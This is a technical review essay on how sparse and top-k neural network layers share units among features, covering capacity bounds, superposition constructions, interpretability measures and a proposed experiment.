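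Hänni and colleagues found that a layer needs far fewer units if only a few features are present at once. They connect each unit to a random subset of the input features and give it a threshold of 1, so it comes on when at least two of those features are present. To read the AND of two features, the next layer averages the units connected to both.

Suppose the layer has 1,024 units and connects each to about 10% of the features, so that any two features share ten units. If four features are present and A and B are among them, the average over the ten units A and B share is about 1.2, with the extra 0.2 coming from the other two features. If A is present and B is not, the average is about 0.3, and if both are absent it is about 0.05. A cutoff at 0.75 separates these cases on average, but ten units are too few to make it reliable. Of the 3,984 pairs with only one feature present, about thirty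 would average above 0.75 by chance.

The proof makes such errors negligible by having any two features share about (ln m)⁴ units, where m is the number of input features. For 1,000 features this is about 2,300 units, more than the layer has. The guarantee therefore applies only to much wider layers, although the required width grows very slowly with m.

This version gives each input feature its own input line. If the inputs are in superposition, each unit also picks up interference from absent features in its subset, so the layer must be wider. The paper's abstract gives about m^(2/3) units, ignoring logarithmic factors, while one of its theorems gives √m. A rough noise estimate supports the larger figure.

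Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of any two features can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. They warn that finding a concept in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Likewise, an estimate of F that counts readable features may include many that the network never uses.

### Removing interference between layers

The averages in this construction are approximate, and the errors can grow exponentially if layers are stacked without correction. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It reads every feature, writes a new random code for each one that is present, and rounds each unit's total to the nearest whole number.

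The rounding step uses pairs of ReLUs. The function

3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

is 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. Adding shifted copies produces a staircase that restores any value within a third of the correct whole number, from −2 to 2. A unit that should be at 1 but receives 1.2 goes back to exactly 1.

The correction works only if the noise on each unit stays below a third, which limits the number of features. With n units and a few features present, each code has about √n units, so each unit belongs to the codes of about F/√n features. The unit reads each of these with an error of about 1/√n. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their total is about

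√(F/√n) / √n = √F / n^(3/4).

This stays small while F is below about n^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 32,768 for 1,024 units. With the corrections, a network of width n can run a logical circuit that handles about n^(3/2) features at each step. The circuit can have many steps, as long as only a few features are on at each one.

Slightly changing an activation in the language model GPT-2 small barely affects its output, which Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence of such correction in a trained model.

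### Counting the functions a layer must be able to compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, by Adler and Shavit, gives an upper limit that holds for any construction. They ask how many bits the weights need for a single architecture to be able to compute any list of F pairwise ANDs by changing only its weights.

A fixed set of F ANDs can be assigned to the outputs in F! different orders, and each order is a different function. Each function needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(F!) bits, which is roughly F · log₂(F/e). For three outputs there are six orders, which take 2.6 bits to distinguish. The 65,536 features that four-unit codes can represent require at least about 954,000 bits. A matrix of on/off connections between two layers of 1,024 units holds 1,048,576 bits, just enough to meet that minimum. With eight bits per connection, the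 matrix could specify at most about 480,000 features.

In general, n² connections of fixed precision can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, while the number of features that n units can represent may grow exponentially with n.

Allowing mistakes lowers the limit only modestly. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, its outputs still distinguish any two functions that differ on more than a fraction 2ε of them. Adler and Shavit show that at least ((1 − 2ε)F)! orders differ from one another by that much. A network that may be wrong on one input in ten still needs about 746,000 bits to compute 65,536 outputs.

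Much of the requirement comes from specifying the order of the outputs. If any order will do, choosing 65,536 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features takes at least 192,000 bits. A hidden layer may be closer to this case, because the next layer can be trained to read the outputs in any order.

The layer that computes all 499,500 ANDs doesn't break the limit, because it always computes the same function. The next layer's weights have to select the ANDs that matter, and the count for the first layer doesn't include those weights.

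### A set of units for each output

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to their limit. It needs about √F · log F units to compute F features, so n units can compute about (n/log n)² features. The network assigns each output feature its own random set of about log F units and connects both of the feature's inputs to that set, so every unit in the set computes the AND of those two inputs.

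The sets overlap, so some units of an absent feature also turn on. A second matrix averages over each set, so one stray unit in a set of ten gives a reading of 0.1. The matrix writes the results in a new code, and a threshold returns every unit to exactly 0 or 1. Errors therefore don't accumulate from layer to layer.

This works if each input feeds at most F^(1/4) outputs, or 16 when F is 65,536. An input that feeds many more would switch on too much of the layer. Adler and Shavit give each such input its own random code and read each AND where two codes overlap, as Hänni and colleagues do. They use a third method for pairs with one input of each kind. The basic design allows only two features to be present at once. Extending it to v features multiplies the number of units by a factor that includes v · 2^v, which is about a million when v is 16.

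The capacity of (n/log n)² has the same form as Willshaw's ln 2 · (n/k)² with k = log₂ n active units. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler task that Adler and Shavit also solve, in which the layer translates each input feature into one particular output feature, replacing the old code with a new one. The layer's matrix sums the connections from each feature's old code to its new one. Apart from scaling, this is the Hebbian rule for storing pairs, with F features in place of M patterns. Each unit belongs to about √F codes, or about n/log n, as in a Willshaw net at capacity.

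The match weakens when several features are present together. The table gives my estimates for two layers of 1,024 units joined by on/off connections, with ten random units per feature. I allow one wrong unit per pass on average and treat connections as independent, as in the Willshaw net.

| Features present | Units on | Features the connections can translate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7,300 |
| 2 | 20 | 2,000 |
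| 3 | 30 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 60 | 560 |

With more features present, a wrong unit receives more signals and is more likely to collect ten of them. By the false-reading formula, a 64-of-1,024 layer could represent about a trillion features with ten-unit codes, six at a time. The connections can translate only 560 of them, or about 790 if ten wrong units per pass are acceptable. Dedicated units would translate 1,024 features without error, and 64 of them could be present at once. With this storage rule, sharing units helps only when at most three features are present.

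### Why the limits n^(3/2) and n² can both hold

The two constructions reach different powers of n partly because they handle interference differently. Borobia and colleagues distinguish between recovering each feature's value and deciding which features are present. When there are more features than units, interference prevents a linear reader from recovering every value exactly, but the reader can still identify the present features exactly if a threshold separates them from the absent ones. Hänni and colleagues' correction layer accepts any pattern of small errors in the values. Adler and Shavit's units are exactly 0 or 1 at the start of each step, so most absent features read as exactly zero.

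Code length explains the rest, according to a rough estimate that I base on the two constructions. Suppose s features are present and each code has c of the n units. The reading of an absent feature is then off by about √(s/n), whatever the value of c. When the layer writes new codes, each unit adds up the errors of all the features whose codes include it, and there are Fc/n of these. If the errors have random signs, their total has a variance of about

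(Fc/n) · (s/n) = Fsc/n².

Keeping this below a fixed level limits F to about n²/(sc). For a fixed s, that limit grows as n^(3/2) with codes of √n units and as n²/log n with codes of log n units. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the weights before the bias are all positive, so the errors add instead of cancelling, and the construction loses another factor of log n.

Short codes hold more features because fewer features share each unit. But one stray unit shifts the reading of a ten-unit code by 0.1, compared with 0.03 for a 32-unit code, so short codes depend more on good thresholds. Hänni and colleagues expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to have few features confined to one or a few units.

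Both estimates assume evenly spread codes, and learned codes are less even. Borobia and colleagues measure this with a feature's leverage, which is roughly how well a linear reader can separate the feature from all the others. The leverages always add up to n, and interference is lowest when they are equal. Uneven leverage accounts for the excess interference in the 40 released matrices. In these matrices, a linear reader was bound to fail on some feature with 4 to 40 fewer features present than in a random code of the same shape. This is the worst case, with the hardest feature and the least favourable activation strengths, so it reveals little about typical inputs.

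Networks trained to minimise squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, while those trained on the fourth power of the error were within 0.02% of the minimum. For the widest networks in the second group, the researchers predicted the failure point before training to within 3%. The advantage over an untrained code shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks grew wider.

### Overlapping codes in trained networks

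Adler and colleagues trained small networks on logical formulas and looked in them for codes like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. Most of the formulas were an OR of several ANDs, such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄". Almost all the networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units.

They call the arrangement feature channel coding, and it can be read from the weights without running the network. In their example, inputs 3 and 6 both have a weight of 1 to units 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 to all other units, so units 4 and 10 are the code for "x₃ and x₆". Trained weights are less regular, so they sorted them into positive, negative and zero and looked for groups of inputs with matching signs on the same units. This recovered the codes and the whole computation for formulas without negated variables and for a simple one-dimensional vision task.

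The shared sign patterns appeared much more often than in random weights and emerged gradually during training. As the formulas grew longer, the network needed more codes than it could fit on its units, and accuracy broke down. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks had another strategy once the codes no longer fit. The limit on packing codes therefore seems to constrain trained networks as well as constructed ones.

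The experiments show that gradient descent can find overlapping codes when a task rewards them, but not how common such codes are in larger models. The researchers chose logical formulas partly because they already knew that overlapping codes could solve them.

### What a top-k rule changes

The following is my reasoning about the constructions, since none of these papers analyses top-k layers.

The counting argument applies unchanged to top-k layers because it doesn't depend on the activation function. A top-k rule has no weights, so it doesn't increase the number of functions the layer can compute.

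The AND gates work only if each unit keeps its fixed threshold. Suppose A and B are both present and each feeds five outputs with ten-unit codes, including a shared output for "A and B". In a layer of 1,024 units, about 12 units receive both signals and about 77 receive only one. With a threshold of 1 and a ReLU, only the 12 stay on. Without the threshold, a top-64 layer keeps the 12 and fills its other 52 places with units that receive only one signal.

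The number of active units must also stay within k. In the example with 1,024 units and 499,500 ANDs, four present features activate about 52 units, which a top-64 layer can keep. Five features activate about 82, so the layer drops some of those units even though every unit is computed correctly.

Top-k sets small errors on losing units to zero, but it doesn't correct errors on winning units, so a unit that should be at 1 and receives 1.2 stays at 1.2. The rounding function of Hänni and colleagues could still work, since its pairs of ReLUs are off for inactive units, but it uses two active units for each one it corrects. Adler and Shavit's threshold would fail, because its second step computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), where y is the output of the first step. The ReLU is on for every unit that should be off, which is nearly the whole layer. A designer would have to replace the threshold with a function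 like the staircase.

The noise estimate still applies if the layer has working thresholds. When the features present use all k active units, sc equals k and the limit of n²/(sc) becomes n²/k. That is 16,384 features for a 64-of-1,024 layer, but the margin needed to keep errors to one wrong unit per pass reduces it to about 430, close to the 560 in the table. Better weights could raise this number, since the covariance rule reached only about a third of Gardner's bound at a coding level of 1%. Even a threefold gain would give little more than the 1,024 features that dedicated units can handle.

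Sparser layers can gain much more from sharing units. With 8 of 8,192 units on, four units per feature and two features present, the calculation used for the table gives about 160,000 features, with each unit in about 78 codes. This assumes that the layer's input comes directly from another layer of 8,192 units. In a transformer, each feed-forward block reads from a vector that is usually narrower than its hidden layer, so there are fewer connections and the limit is lower.

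## Checking the prediction in trained networks

Predicting reuse requires knowing how many features there are and how many are present at once, and nobody knows either number for a layer of a trained language model. Researchers can plant the features themselves, so that they know both numbers, or measure something related to reuse that doesn't require a list of features.

### Measuring how many features a unit serves

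With planted features, an experimenter can switch on one feature at a time and record how each unit responds. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, score each unit by dividing its strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A unit that responds to one feature scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to ten scores 0.1. They count a unit as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Many weak responses can lower the score as much as a few strong ones. A unit that responds to one feature at full strength and to 511 others at 1% scores 0.16, about the same as a unit that responds equally to six features.

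The test must be changed to work on a top-k layer. Suppose four units represent a feature, and it is the only feature present in a layer with k = 64. The top-k rule keeps those four units and up to 60 others with the next-largest inputs. Unless a ReLU sets the others to zero, they seem to respond to the feature too. Presenting each feature with varying sets of other features would separate the units that represent it from those kept only to bring the total to 64.

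The result also depends on which features the experimenter treats as elementary. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) builds a small classifier by hand for points in a plane. Each of its four first-layer units detects one of x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0. In a second network, each of three first-layer units combines both coordinates. Relative to the x and y axes, the first network's units are monosemantic and the second's are polysemantic, but these labels are reversed if the axes are turned by 45°.

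The average number of features per unit should leave out idle units, because they lower it without making any working unit easier to interpret. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) counts the units that are ever active in top-k autoencoders trained on the activations of image models. A larger k brought more units into use, and a wider layer left a larger fraction idle.

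If the features are unknown, researchers can look at the inputs that activate a unit. Takahashi and colleagues use two such measures for their top-k language models. For token entropy, they add up a unit's activation on each vocabulary token, divide each sum by the total, and compute the entropy of the resulting shares. The entropy is zero for a unit that responds only to one token, such as "work", and high for a unit that responds equally to many tokens.

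Token entropy can underestimate or overestimate how many meanings a unit has. Common tokens dominate it, because the formula adds up activation over the whole text instead of averaging over each token's occurrences. If a unit responds equally strongly to "the" and to "quark", nearly all of its activation falls on "the", so it scores almost zero despite having two unrelated meanings. A unit that represents only "text about history" would score high, because it responds to thousands of different words.

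Semantic entropy is meant to deal with the second problem. Takahashi and colleagues select the tokens that strongly activate a unit and compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair. They sort these similarities into 1,000 bins, give more weight to frequent tokens, and take the entropy of the result. But this measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. If a unit responds to two equally common tokens, half of the weight falls on the comparison of each token with itself and half on the comparison between the two, so the entropy is one bit whether the tokens are synonyms or unrelated.

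### A language model with 64 active units per hidden state

Takahashi and colleagues applied the top-k rule to the hidden state, the vector that each transformer layer passes to the next, rather than to the hidden layer of the feed-forward block, which is the closer counterpart of the memories in the earlier calculations. The models have 8, 16 or 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 or 2,048 units. All layers except the last two keep 64 units on, and the other units in those layers fade out gradually during the first fifth of training. They trained each model on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

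In an ordinary 24-layer model, token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, fell sharply around layers 5 to 7, and rose again to 8 or 9 near the output. In the top-k models it stayed between 6 and 7 in every sparse layer. Semantic entropy fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. The 2,048-unit model had the lowest values on both measures, and both rose sharply in the last two layers, where the top-k rule doesn't apply.

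With these figures, each unit could still respond to many tokens. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm for token entropy. An entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to a unit that responds equally to about 400 to 1,100 tokens if the logarithm is natural, or 64 to 128 if it is base 2.

A random code would also lower the entropy. If each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had its own random set of 64 active units out of 1,024, each unit would respond to about 2,000 unrelated tokens. If all tokens were equally common, a unit's entropy would be ln 2,000, or 7.6, compared with 10.4 for a unit that responds to every token. The difference, 2.8, is ln(n/k), and it is about as large as the drop Takahashi and colleagues measured in the early layers. In base 2 the drop would be 4, which is more than they measured. Random codes would also give lower entropy in the wider model, because doubling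 the width to 2,048 lowers it by a further 0.7, or by 1 in base 2.

The predicted reuse falls with width too. For 10,000 features and k = 64, each code needs four units in a layer of 1,024 and three in a layer of 2,048, so reuse falls from 39 features per unit to 15. The wider model's lower entropy agrees with this prediction but can't confirm it, because a random code would show the same trend. A comparison with random sparse codes, which the paper does not make, would show how much of the fall comes from what the units have learned.

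The steering experiments are better evidence that some units have a definite meaning. Takahashi and colleagues picked units with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most. They then added a constant to one unit's activation while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time". Raising a "history" unit produced a passage about Romans and Greeks, and raising a "number" unit produced strings of number words. Raising the "work" unit produced a story about a power plant and a huge engine, so that label is somewhat loose. During training, the "work" unit responded selectively in the lower layers within the first 1,000 steps and later in nearly all layers.

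The researchers chose units for their low entropy, so these examples are weak evidence about the typical unit. The experiment also doesn't test whether the chosen units are dedicated. Adding a large constant shows how a unit affects the output when it is very active, and the effect could be the same if the unit normally worked as part of a group.

The sparse models also lost some ability. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

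| 24-layer model | Validation perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 units, ordinary | 11.8 | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| 1,024 units, top-k | 15.0 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| 2,048 units, ordinary | 9.3 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| 2,048 units, top-k | 11.6 | 32.6% | 27.9% |

ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, most with four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. The larger sparse model scored 31 points below the ordinary model on it, losing most of the advantage over guessing, although the paper's text describes the sparse model's accuracies as within "just a few points" of the ordinary model's. On some other tests the sparse models did as well or better. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the smaller sparse model scored 33.3%, against 31.6% for its ordinary counterpart. A top-k model with 2,048 units has about the same validation perplexity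 as an ordinary model with 1,024.

Two more sets of runs used 8-layer models, one varying k and the other the width. With 1,024 units, validation perplexity fell from 18.8 at k = 8 to 16.1 at k = 64, but only to 15.8 at k = 512, against 14.7 for the ordinary model. Most of the perplexity increase from crowding had therefore gone by k = 64, and some other effect of the top-k rule must account for the remaining gap to the ordinary model. With k = 64, widening the hidden state from 1,024 to 4,096 units lowered perplexity from 16.1 to 10.2, but a wider model also has more weights, so this improvement isn't due to sparser codes alone. The accuracies in the runs that varied k are not reliable, because those for k = 8 match those for k = 64 to the last digit, and those for k = 128 match the ordinary model's. No entropies are given for either set of runs, so they don't show how reuse changes with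 k.

### Kanerva's memory with learned addresses

Forgetting in the trained version of sparse distributed memory gives indirect evidence about unit reuse. Bricken and colleagues trained the network to recognise ten classes of small photographs, two classes at a time, and then tested it on all ten. If the units used for the first two classes are also used for the last two, later training overwrites what they stored. A network that recognises only the last two classes scores 20%.

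They first trained the hidden layer on a larger set of images, so that its units spread out over the kinds of input that occur. The memory's inputs were 256 numbers per image, which a separate, frozen network had computed. These are the results for networks with 10,000 hidden units:

| Network | Active units | Accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | not fixed | 21% |
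| ReLU network with elastic weight consolidation | not fixed | 65% |
| Trained sparse distributed memory | 10 | 71% |
| FlyModel | 32 | 82% |
| Trained memory with elastic weight consolidation | 10 | 86% |
| Network trained on all classes at once | not fixed | 93% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes. FlyModel imitates a circuit in the fruit fly's brain and also uses a top-k rule, but its incoming weights are sparse and fixed.

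A top-k rule alone did not prevent forgetting. With 1,000 units, the complete design reached 63% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 20% when the researchers either stopped normalising the weights or gave each hidden unit an adjustable offset. A few units then developed large weights or offsets, were selected for nearly every input, and were retrained on every new pair of classes.

Even in a layer that works well, each unit responds to many items. The training set has 50,000 photographs, so with 10 of 10,000 units active for each photograph, a unit is active for 50 photographs on average. Those 50 could all show the same class. If the ten classes divided the units evenly, each class would have 1,000 units, and each unit would respond to about 50 photographs from its class alone. The accuracy figures suggest some separation by class, but they don't measure how complete it is. A class is also much broader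 than a feature such as an ear or a wheel, so a unit that responds only to dogs may still respond to several features.

Dead units leave fewer units to represent the inputs. Bricken and colleagues traced some of them to the training method. Many optimisers use a running average of each weight's past gradients to choose the next step. When a unit turns off after being active for a few batches, such an optimiser may keep moving its weights in an outdated direction, which can push the unit out of the top k permanently. Plain gradient descent without the running average avoided this. Many units also died when the memory was trained together with the network that supplied its inputs, and more died at smaller values of k. The researchers think this happened because the inputs kept changing while the units were adapting to them.

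Smaller values of k generally reduced forgetting but gave worse accuracy on the larger image set used at the start. When the researchers trained the whole network on all ten classes together, it matched an ordinary ReLU layer only if k was at least 250, whether the layer had 1,000 or 10,000 units. By the counting argument, the wider layer should have needed fewer active units. Dead units may explain why it didn't. With a set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few.

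### Why a single active unit can have several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes attempts to make language models interpretable by forcing their activations to be sparse. In the most extreme version, only one unit could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no two units can combine to represent a feature, but individual units were still polysemantic.

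They explain why with a small example. A network has a single unit, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each determines which token comes next. The network predicts that token, and its loss is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. When the network can't tell m equally likely tokens apart, its loss on them is ln m.

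If the unit is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly. For the other three features it has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is

¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the unit is on for both A and B, the network always has two tokens to choose from, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

So the loss is lower when the unit stands for two unrelated features, although the network then never knows the exact answer.

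In general, a unit lowers the loss by the entropy of its on/off state. A unit that is on a quarter of the time lowers it by 0.81 bits, and one that is on half of the time lowers it by 1 bit. A unit dedicated to a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens lowers it by only about 0.0015 bits. Such a unit becomes more informative as it takes on more features, as long as it is on less than half of the time.

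The counting bounds don't explain this kind of sharing. They count a feature only if a reader can tell whether it is present. When only one unit is active, two features on the same unit always look alike, so sharing adds no identifiable features. Cross-entropy loss, however, also falls when the active unit only narrows down the possibilities. For example, a layer might have 1,024 units, one active at a time, and 10,240 equally common features that never occur together. The loss is 8.2 nats if 1,023 units represent one feature each and the last represents all the others, but 2.3 if each unit represents ten features. With no information, it would be 9.2.

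The pigeonhole argument doesn't determine whether a layer with too few units will drop features or share units. Under cross-entropy, sharing can give a much lower loss than dropping features. Sharing has no apparent benefit in the example when there are enough units, because with four units and one active at a time, giving each of the four features its own unit brings the loss to zero.

A top-k layer can create a similar pressure even with many units active, because it fixes how often the average unit can be on. With 64 of 1,024 units active, the average unit is on 6.25% of the time. If each unit stood for one feature and each feature occurred on 1% of tokens, only about ten of the 64 active units would be needed on an average token. If the text contained more useful features than the layer has units, the remaining active units could help represent the extra features, either through combinations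 of several units or through units that each stand for several unrelated features.

The effect depends on the loss. With squared error, the two solutions in Anthropic's example have the same average error. Suppose the network outputs a probability for each of the four tokens, and the error is the sum of squared differences from the correct answer. If the unit is on only for A, the error is 0 for A and 2/3 for each of the other features, which averages 0.5 when the features are equally common. If the unit is on for A and B, the error is always 0.5. With unequal frequencies, the dedicated unit can have a lower error. If A occurs 40% of the time and the others 20% each, the average error is 0.40 for a unit dedicated to A and 0.47 for a unit that A and B share. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues note that networks trained with squared error need not have the problem, but language models use cross-entropy,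 and they concluded that changes to the architecture won't make language models fully monosemantic. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which they trained with a squared-error loss.

### Specialised units in ordinary layers

The tie under squared error also appears in larger networks. Jermyn and colleagues planted 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so an average input contained eight. They compressed each input into 64 numbers and trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to recover all 512 features. With 1,024 hidden units, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the other four had units just short of the cutoff for monosemanticity. At low rates, many units were polysemantic. Because all these networks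 had the same number of features and units and reached the same loss, a capacity calculation can't predict which solution training will reach.

The researchers steered training towards the monosemantic solution by starting every unit with a negative offset, which keeps it off unless its input is strong, and letting the offset shrink slowly until the unit began to respond. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate. They still had about as many polysemantic units as numbers in the compressed input (65 for 64 numbers, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128). Together these units made a linear adjustment to the output.

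Above 512 hidden units, or one per feature, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss than the polysemantic ones. With 256 to 512 units, they had slightly higher loss. Jermyn and colleagues suggest, with little confidence, that networks use polysemantic units to cope with having too few units for their task. Monosemantic units began to disappear when about 16 features were present at once, and hardly any were left at about 128. A ReLU layer doesn't limit how many units are on, so the crowding here came from encoding the input in 64 numbers.

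*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) reports specialised units even when nothing in the training procedure encourages them. The researchers trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on data from 25 or 50 clusters. Each cluster had its own centre and its own direction along which the correct output varied, so the network had to identify each input's cluster and then apply that cluster's rule. The researchers called a unit specialised if its weights pointed within about 26° of the plane containing its cluster's centre and direction. They then measured what share of the unit's squared activation came from that cluster.

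Specialised units are not always monosemantic. In the 25-cluster networks with GELU units, a smoothed form of ReLU, 78% of the units that mattered were specialised, but fewer than half of these got most of their activation from their own cluster. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of important units that pass both tests:

| Type of unit | 25 clusters | 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% |
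| GELU | 36% | 49% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% |

Each input belongs to only one cluster, and the layer has at least 80 units per cluster, so capacity doesn't require any unit to serve two clusters. Yet most of the important ReLU units failed at least one test. ReGLU and SwiGLU units multiply two weighted sums of the input, one of which acts as a gate. In the 25-cluster networks, about 180 ReGLU units were specialised, roughly seven per cluster, so clusters also had more units than they needed.

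Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified version of the task and very small initial weights, every unit lines up with a single cluster early in training. The unit's random starting point determines which cluster, and each is equally likely. Covering all K clusters with a failure probability of at most η therefore takes about K · ln(K/η) units, or 196 for 25 clusters and a 1% chance of failure. If the units in a 1,024-unit layer were matched to 800 features in the same way, about 220 features would get no unit, even though there are more units than features. Competition in a top-k layer might spread the units more evenly, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

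The evidence from large language models concerns particular tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of feed-forward units that accounts for how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. They tested each set by replacing the activations of all other units with their averages and checking whether the model still favoured the right verb. About 200 units were enough to reproduce nearly the same behaviour, similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. When the researchers used the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, they needed about a hundred times as many.

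They think the difference arises because the block applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to align with individual units during training. The block's output is a weighted sum of those units, and no such function acts on its coordinates. The same argument applies to the baseline in the top-k language models. The top-k rule encourages features to align with single coordinates of the hidden state, but an ordinary hidden state has no similar constraint. Part of the fall in entropy may therefore come from this alignment, and a comparison with the feed-forward units of the ordinary model would be fairer.

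In a second task, Llama had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 units with large effects and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" with two units and "say a capital" with four. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Adjusting one of the "say a capital" units made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

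Groups of two to six units per concept resemble the short codes in the capacity calculation, although the researchers selected the groups by hand. The experiment identifies the units that matter for one question, but the same units may matter for thousands of others, so it does not show whether they are dedicated. Measuring reuse would require finding circuits for many unrelated tasks and counting how often the same unit appears.

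### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary k, the width and the number of planted features together in a top-k hidden layer and count the features per unit. Takahashi and colleagues varied k and the width but did not know the features. Jermyn and colleagues knew the features and varied the width, but their layers had no limit on active units. Combining the two designs would take little compute because the networks are small.

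At first, each planted feature should have its own input line, so that the connections into the layer don't limit what it can do. The network then passes its input through a ReLU and a top-k rule and has to report which features were present. The formulas for random codes, with one false reading allowed per input, predict the following:

| Units | Active units | Features | Present at once | Predicted features per unit |
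|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 512 | 8 | 1 or fewer possible |
| 1,024 | 16 | 8,192 | 4 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 8,192 | 4 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 8,192 | 4 | 40 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 8,192 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 8,192 | 32 | undetermined, because the codes need 128 active units |

In these predictions, reuse rises slowly with k and falls by more than half when the layer doubles in width. Later runs could compress the inputs to a few hundred numbers, as in a transformer, to test how much the incoming connections matter.

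To find each feature's code, the experimenter would present the feature with random sets of others and pick out the units that are on much more often when it is present than when it is absent. The average number of features per unit should include only working units. The experimenter should also report the distribution, because an average can hide a mixture of dedicated and heavily shared units. Reading the codes from the weights, as Adler and colleagues did for feature channel coding, would check the result.

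Each setting needs several learning rates and random starts, because Jermyn and colleagues found very different solutions with the same loss. Each also needs to be trained with both squared error, where the network outputs a value for each feature, and cross-entropy, where it predicts one token that depends on the features present. Anthropic's example suggests that cross-entropy would put unrelated features on the same unit more often. If reuse in the 512-feature setting were well above one, the cause would be training rather than a lack of capacity. If reuse stayed near one with 8,192 features while the loss rose, the layer would be leaving features out instead of sharing units.
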